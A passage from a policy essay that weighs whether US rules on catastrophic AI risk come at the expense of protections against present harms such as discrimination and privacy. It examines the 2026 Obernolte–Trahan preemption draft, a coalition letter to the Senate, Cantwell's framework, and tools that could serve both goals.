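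The second claim therefore looks doubtful for 2023 and unproven for the years since. Testing it properly would take several years of figures on how many officials enforce each kind of law, how much they spend and how many cases they bring. Even if discrimination cases fell, laws on catastrophe might not be the cause, since a new president can cut enforcement for unrelated reasons.

### What the June 2026 draft would have traded

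The third claim is easiest to test when companies or their allies offer rules on catastrophe in return for fewer rules on something else. Federal preemption of state law makes such a trade possible because many Republicans want one national standard and many Democrats want binding rules. The Washington Legal Foundation argued in a June commentary (WLF 2026) that preempting state AI laws would take a compromise between the parties, even with all three branches of government involved.

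Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had just released a proposal to preempt state AI laws. Obernolte, a Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to support such a bill, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Trahan wrote that the announcement of the hacking abilities of Mythos, a frontier model, motivated her to support it. This helps critics who say that laws on catastrophe come at the expense of present harms, because it suggests that fear of Mythos made a Democrat more willing to accept preemption.

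The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would have stopped states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In return, large frontier developers would have had to follow safety frameworks, report serious incidents and hire licensed auditors, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The federal duties on frameworks and audits would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

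Trahan's office listed the main state laws the draft would have affected. The entry for Colorado is an inference from the text:

| State protection | Mainly addresses | Effect of the draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Catastrophe | A federal version replaces them, and state attorneys general can help enforce it |
| California's AB 2013, under which developers publish summaries of their training data | Present harms, such as misuse of private or copyrighted material | Displaced |
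| California's SB 942, on watermarks for AI-made images, audio and video | Present harms, such as deception | Partly displaced, with voluntary federal standards instead |
| Colorado's 2026 act on automated decisions | Present harms, such as discrimination | Kept, because it covers the use of AI after release |
| General laws on civil rights, labour, copyright, privacy and child sexual abuse material | Mostly present harms | Kept |
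| Claims under state common law, including product liability | Both | Kept |

The draft would mostly have replaced state rules on catastrophe with federal ones. But it would also have freed AI companies from one California law on present harms and part of another, so the critics were partly right. One of these laws, AB 2013, applies to developers of every size. Under the draft, a start-up that trained a small model on people's medical records would no longer have had to publish a summary of its data, and no federal duty would have replaced the state one.

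The draft could also have blocked future state laws. It defined "development" to include testing a model before release to decide whether it meets safety thresholds. It might therefore have blocked a state law requiring developers to check hiring models for racial bias before selling them, though probably not one requiring employers to run the same check before using them. Losing the requirement on developers would matter most for prevention, since a developer can fix a bias once before thousands of employers buy the model.

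The line between development and use wasn't clear either. A finished product adds a watermark when it creates a picture, which sounds like use, but Trahan's office expected the draft to displace part of the watermark law. Courts would have had to settle such cases.

The draft did address some present harms. According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it would have raised the maximum fines for several kinds of fraud from $1 million to $2 million and increased penalties when the criminal used AI. Employers would have had to say in layoff notices when AI was a substantial factor. These provisions might have helped, but they would have applied to fraudsters and employers, while the two California laws impose duties on AI companies.

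Obernolte and Trahan had a reasonable argument for a national law, which DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes: "risks created by AI don't stop at state lines". OpenAI also wanted a federal law on frontier AI. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the company published a blueprint for federal rules that same week, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was meeting congressional leaders. This doesn't show that OpenAI wanted a federal law in order to escape California's watermark rules.

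Groups that worry about catastrophe were among the draft's most vocal opponents. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson of ARI called preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed accepting preemption in exchange, partly because states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection. Their opposition suggests that these groups don't see present harms as a distraction, since they could have given up those state protections to get action on catastrophic risk.

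The trade has not happened. The July version of the FRONTIER Act limited preemption to rules on catastrophic risk, and all three serious bills before Congress in December would leave stronger state laws in force. A future bill could still make the trade, because any federal law needs President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and Trump has demanded a single national standard.

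### The letter to the Senate

The September 2026 letter to the Senate from ARI and 19 other organisations is the clearest sign of an alliance between groups that work on present harms and groups that work on catastrophe. In it, each side asked for something the other cares about. Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen, which work mainly on consumer protection, children's media and corporate power, asked for binding standards against catastrophic risk. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, which focus on catastrophe, joined them in asking Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

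The alliance is narrower than the list of signatories suggests. The letter includes no demand for new rules on discrimination, fraud or privacy. EPIC, which fought to keep Colorado's protections for job applicants, didn't sign it. An organisation also gives up little by signing a letter, compared with opposing a bill that contains most of what it wants.

A stronger bill could divide the signatories. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that states should keep full authority "unless and until" Congress enacts and implements a truly strong federal framework, which leaves room to accept some preemption afterwards. If Congress offered government testing of every frontier model in return for displacing state laws on training data, an organisation worried mainly about extinction might accept, while one worried mainly about privacy might not. In the letter, the signatories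 ask Congress to let states go further than federal law. That would rule out such a deal, but they are not bound to keep insisting on it.

### Starting broadly or narrowly

Tokson, Arbel and Lin argue in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2024) that reducing present harms and preventing catastrophe mostly help each other. When new dangers appear, legislators can amend existing rules on present harms instead of starting from nothing. For example, a government that already screened models for bias before release could also test whether they help with biological weapons. Fear of catastrophe can in turn bring money and votes from people who wouldn't normally campaign against discrimination. The safety researchers Brauner and Chan similarly argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that addressing current problems could help prevent extinction.

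California fits this account fairly well because it has passed both kinds of law. Colorado shows a weakness in the account, since legislators can also amend a law by removing most of its duties. The argument about money and votes is plausible, but the June draft suggests the votes may come with conditions. Tokson and colleagues recognise the danger from companies and criticise technology executives who talk only about long-term risks while fighting meaningful regulation today.

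Michael Frank argued in 2023 that Congress should start more narrowly, with existential risk. He gave three reasons in *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. First, both parties took existential risk seriously, and their agreement might not survive if Congress began with more divisive subjects. Second, even a small risk of extinction deserves attention; NASA, for example, spends $150 million a year tracking asteroids. Third, starting with the worst harms would make it easier to avoid overregulation.

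Frank wanted existing agencies to handle other harms under the laws they already enforced, which depends on the agencies doing the work. A 2019 executive order told them to write plans for regulating AI, but by December 2022 only five of the 41 major agencies had complied. CSIS wanted Congress to set deadlines for the agencies, so even this narrow approach needs some legislation on present harms.

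The two sides disagree mainly about how legislators would vote on a bill if they liked only half of it. Suppose that in a legislature of 100 members, 55 want rules on catastrophe, 48 want rules on discrimination and 30 want both. As separate bills, the first passes and the second fails. A combined bill gets 73 votes if members support it whenever they like at least one half, as Tokson and colleagues would hope. If members reject any bill with a half they dislike, as Frank worries they would, the combined bill gets only 30 votes and the legislature passes nothing.

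### Cantwell's combined framework

Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October 2026 addresses both catastrophic risk and present harms. *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) lists its six principles. Most concern federal safety standards, testing, disclosure and cooperation, including an independent audit before the release of any model the rules cover. The fifth is to protect children, support workers and keep people in charge of consequential AI decisions.

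A combined law has a clear advantage for people who fear that one set of protections will be traded for the other, because its supporters would vote for both together. It could also prevent gaps and duplication. Stiffler (2026), in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, describes existing efforts by states, companies and the White House as uncoordinated.

But the two halves of a combined law would apply to different people. A handful of developers make frontier models, while many thousands of employers, landlords and lenders use software to make decisions about people. If the law covered only models above a computing threshold, it would miss most hiring software. If it covered all AI, a small company selling a program that ranks job applicants might need a plan for what to do if it lost control of the program. So a sensible combined law would contain two sets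 of rules anyway, with separate definitions and probably separate officials.

The EU's AI Act combines both kinds of rules in one law, but this hasn't guaranteed them equal treatment. In May 2026, EU bodies agreed to postpone the act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, by 16 months, while its duties for the most capable models stayed in force. Having two separate laws in the US wouldn't make such a delay harder, but if courts struck down one, supporters of the other could keep working.

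Cantwell has published principles but no bill, so the hardest choices are still open. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework could help consumers and industry only if it overrides state law. If Cantwell agreed to override state law in exchange for Republican votes, the combined law would need strong rules on discrimination and fraud, not just a sentence about human oversight, to make up for the lost state protections.

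### Tools for both goals

Whatever the number of laws, some tools can serve both goals:

| Tool | Use against catastrophe | Use against present harms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protection for whistleblowers | An employee reports that managers ignored a dangerous test result | An employee reports that a lending model illegally penalises women |
| Red-teaming | Finds help with weapons | Finds abusive or biased answers |
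| Incident reports | Warn officials that a model has escaped | Warn officials about a new kind of scam |
| Liability | Weak for losses larger than a company can pay | Useful when victims can trace the harm |
| Security for model weights | Keeps dangerous models from thieves | Little use |
| Emergency halt | Stops a model that could cause a disaster | Rarely worth the disruption |
| Notice and appeal for people whom software rejects | No use | Lets an applicant correct an error |

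How much a tool helps depends on what legislators write. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that most frontier laws and proposals protect whistleblowers, but SB 53 protects only certain employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of that law. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan was broader in one respect, because employees and contractors could report any violation of federal law related to AI, including illegal discrimination. It was less useful for reporting dangers that broke no law.

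Auditors under the same draft would have judged only whether a developer was controlling catastrophic risk. Adding checks for present harms could be fairly cheap. Suppose it costs $1 million to give an auditor secure access to a model, another $1 million to test for dangerous abilities and $500,000 to test for bias. One auditor could do both tests for $2.5 million, while two auditors would each need access, bringing the total to $3.5 million.

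Testing the model would still miss much of the discrimination, because bias also depends on how customers use the model. A model might rank applicants fairly when the auditor tests it and unfairly after an employer instructs it to favour people who live near the office. An investigator would have to send matched applications to the employer to detect this, and the developer's auditor would have no reason to do so.
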